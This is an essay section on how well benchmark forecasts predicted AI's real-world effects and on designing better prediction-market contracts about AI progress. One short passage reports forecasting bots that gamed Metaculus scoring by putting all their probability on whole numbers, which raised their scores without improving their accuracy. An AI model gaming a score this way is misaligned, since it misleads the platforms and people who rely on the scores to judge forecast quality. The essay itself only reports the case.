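### What a correct benchmark forecast leaves out

People often forecast benchmarks because they care about AI's wider effects, but benchmark forecasts can be accurate when forecasts of those effects are not. The AI Digest survey, which was under way when o3 was announced, was close on most benchmarks. But the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

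Some of the error came from the survey form, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from a starting figure of $6.4 billion. So the old starting figure explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, which was faster than the median forecast implied.

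Respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the whole year. Confusing the two would not have changed the answer of anyone who multiplied the figure on the form by an expected growth rate.

Skill at forecasting benchmarks didn't prevent forecasters from underestimating revenue. Cotra finished third in the survey but predicted revenue of about $17 billion. AI 2027 came closer, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone, when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Superforecasters were too low again the following year. Todd reports that they expected combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

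Other real-world measures have fallen short of what benchmark results suggest. The survey's median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. The benchmark trend implied that by September 2026 a leading model could complete tasks nearly 27 hours long with an 80% success rate, while the companies' data implied a task length of 9 to 12 minutes.

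The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam derived the 27 hours from an index of other benchmarks, the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could complete, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even so, revenue exceeded expectations while AI's performance on real research work lagged far behind the benchmarks. No single correction can turn a benchmark price into a forecast of AI's effects, so anyone who cares about revenue or research needs a separate question about it.

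### Designing better contracts

Prices on a set of score ranges give more information than the price on a single threshold. A price of 30 cents on "at least 70%" could mean traders expect 65% or 40%, and prices on ranges would show which. But ranges divide traders' money among many thinly traded contracts, most priced low enough for the longshot bias to matter. The range limits can also become obsolete overnight, as they did in Manifold's first FrontierMath market after o3.

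Forecasting platforms can ask for a full probability distribution instead, but the scores can then be misleading. Metaculus found that some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. It had to convert the affected questions to a different format.

On a conditional question, traders bet on what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether an AI will reach 70% on Granite by December if a certain model comes out by June. If the condition fails, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. These questions are useful for regime changes because traders estimate the effect of a surprise in advance. If the price is 80 cents with a release and 30 cents without one, a forecaster already knows roughly how much to change the forecast when the release comes.

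But refunds make these contracts unattractive to trade. If the condition has a 20% chance of being met, a trade with an expected profit of ten cents when it is met has an overall expected profit of only two cents. Alexander also objects that a conditional price need not show cause and effect. For example, scores might be higher if Congress passes an AI safety law even though the law has no effect on them, because Congress may be more likely to act when models are improving quickly.

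AI forecasters can answer conditional questions without refunds, but the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. AI forecasters could in principle separate causes by considering many combinations of circumstances, such as the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which are far too many for a panel of people to consider. The institute tests causal forecasts with a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

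Fixing the benchmark version, as the survey did for Cybench, stops the maintainer from changing the question after people have traded. But Anthropic reproduced only 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, or 82%. On all 40, its score would have been either 80% or 82.5%, so a contract with an 82% threshold would have depended on the missing task.

Keeping a benchmark version unchanged also preserves its faulty problems, and the benchmark can become too easy. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours when it tested Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 12-hour result ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The outcome of a contract on whether the next model passes 24 hours on that suite could depend mostly on measurement noise.

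A fallback source can allow a question to resolve when the main source disappears or publishes nothing. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament, and a second source might have prevented some of those annulments. But sources can disagree widely, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did over o3-mini. If a model has a 40% chance of passing the threshold on the maintainer's test and an 80% chance on the developer's own, and there is a 25% chance that the developer's result is used as the fallback, the correct price is 50 cents, which matches the probability of passing neither test. A developer might also withhold its model from the maintainer so that its own, higher score counts.

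Subsidised liquidity addresses thin trading. A sponsor can fund an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, using a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson. To raise the price from p to p′, other traders must spend

k × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

where k sets the depth of the market. If the market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most k × ln 2, so a budget of $1,000 allows a k of about 1,443. Suppose the price later stands at 30 cents and news raises the true chance to 60%. A trader who corrects the price spends about $807 and can expect a profit of $277. On the thin Granite contract, correcting a ten-cent error was worth less than $50.

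The objection to subsidizing a market is that the sponsor's money goes to whoever trades first. After an announcement, that may be someone with a fast news feed and no particular insight into AI. Before the announcement, it may be an employee of the lab, so a larger subsidy also increases the reward for leaking.
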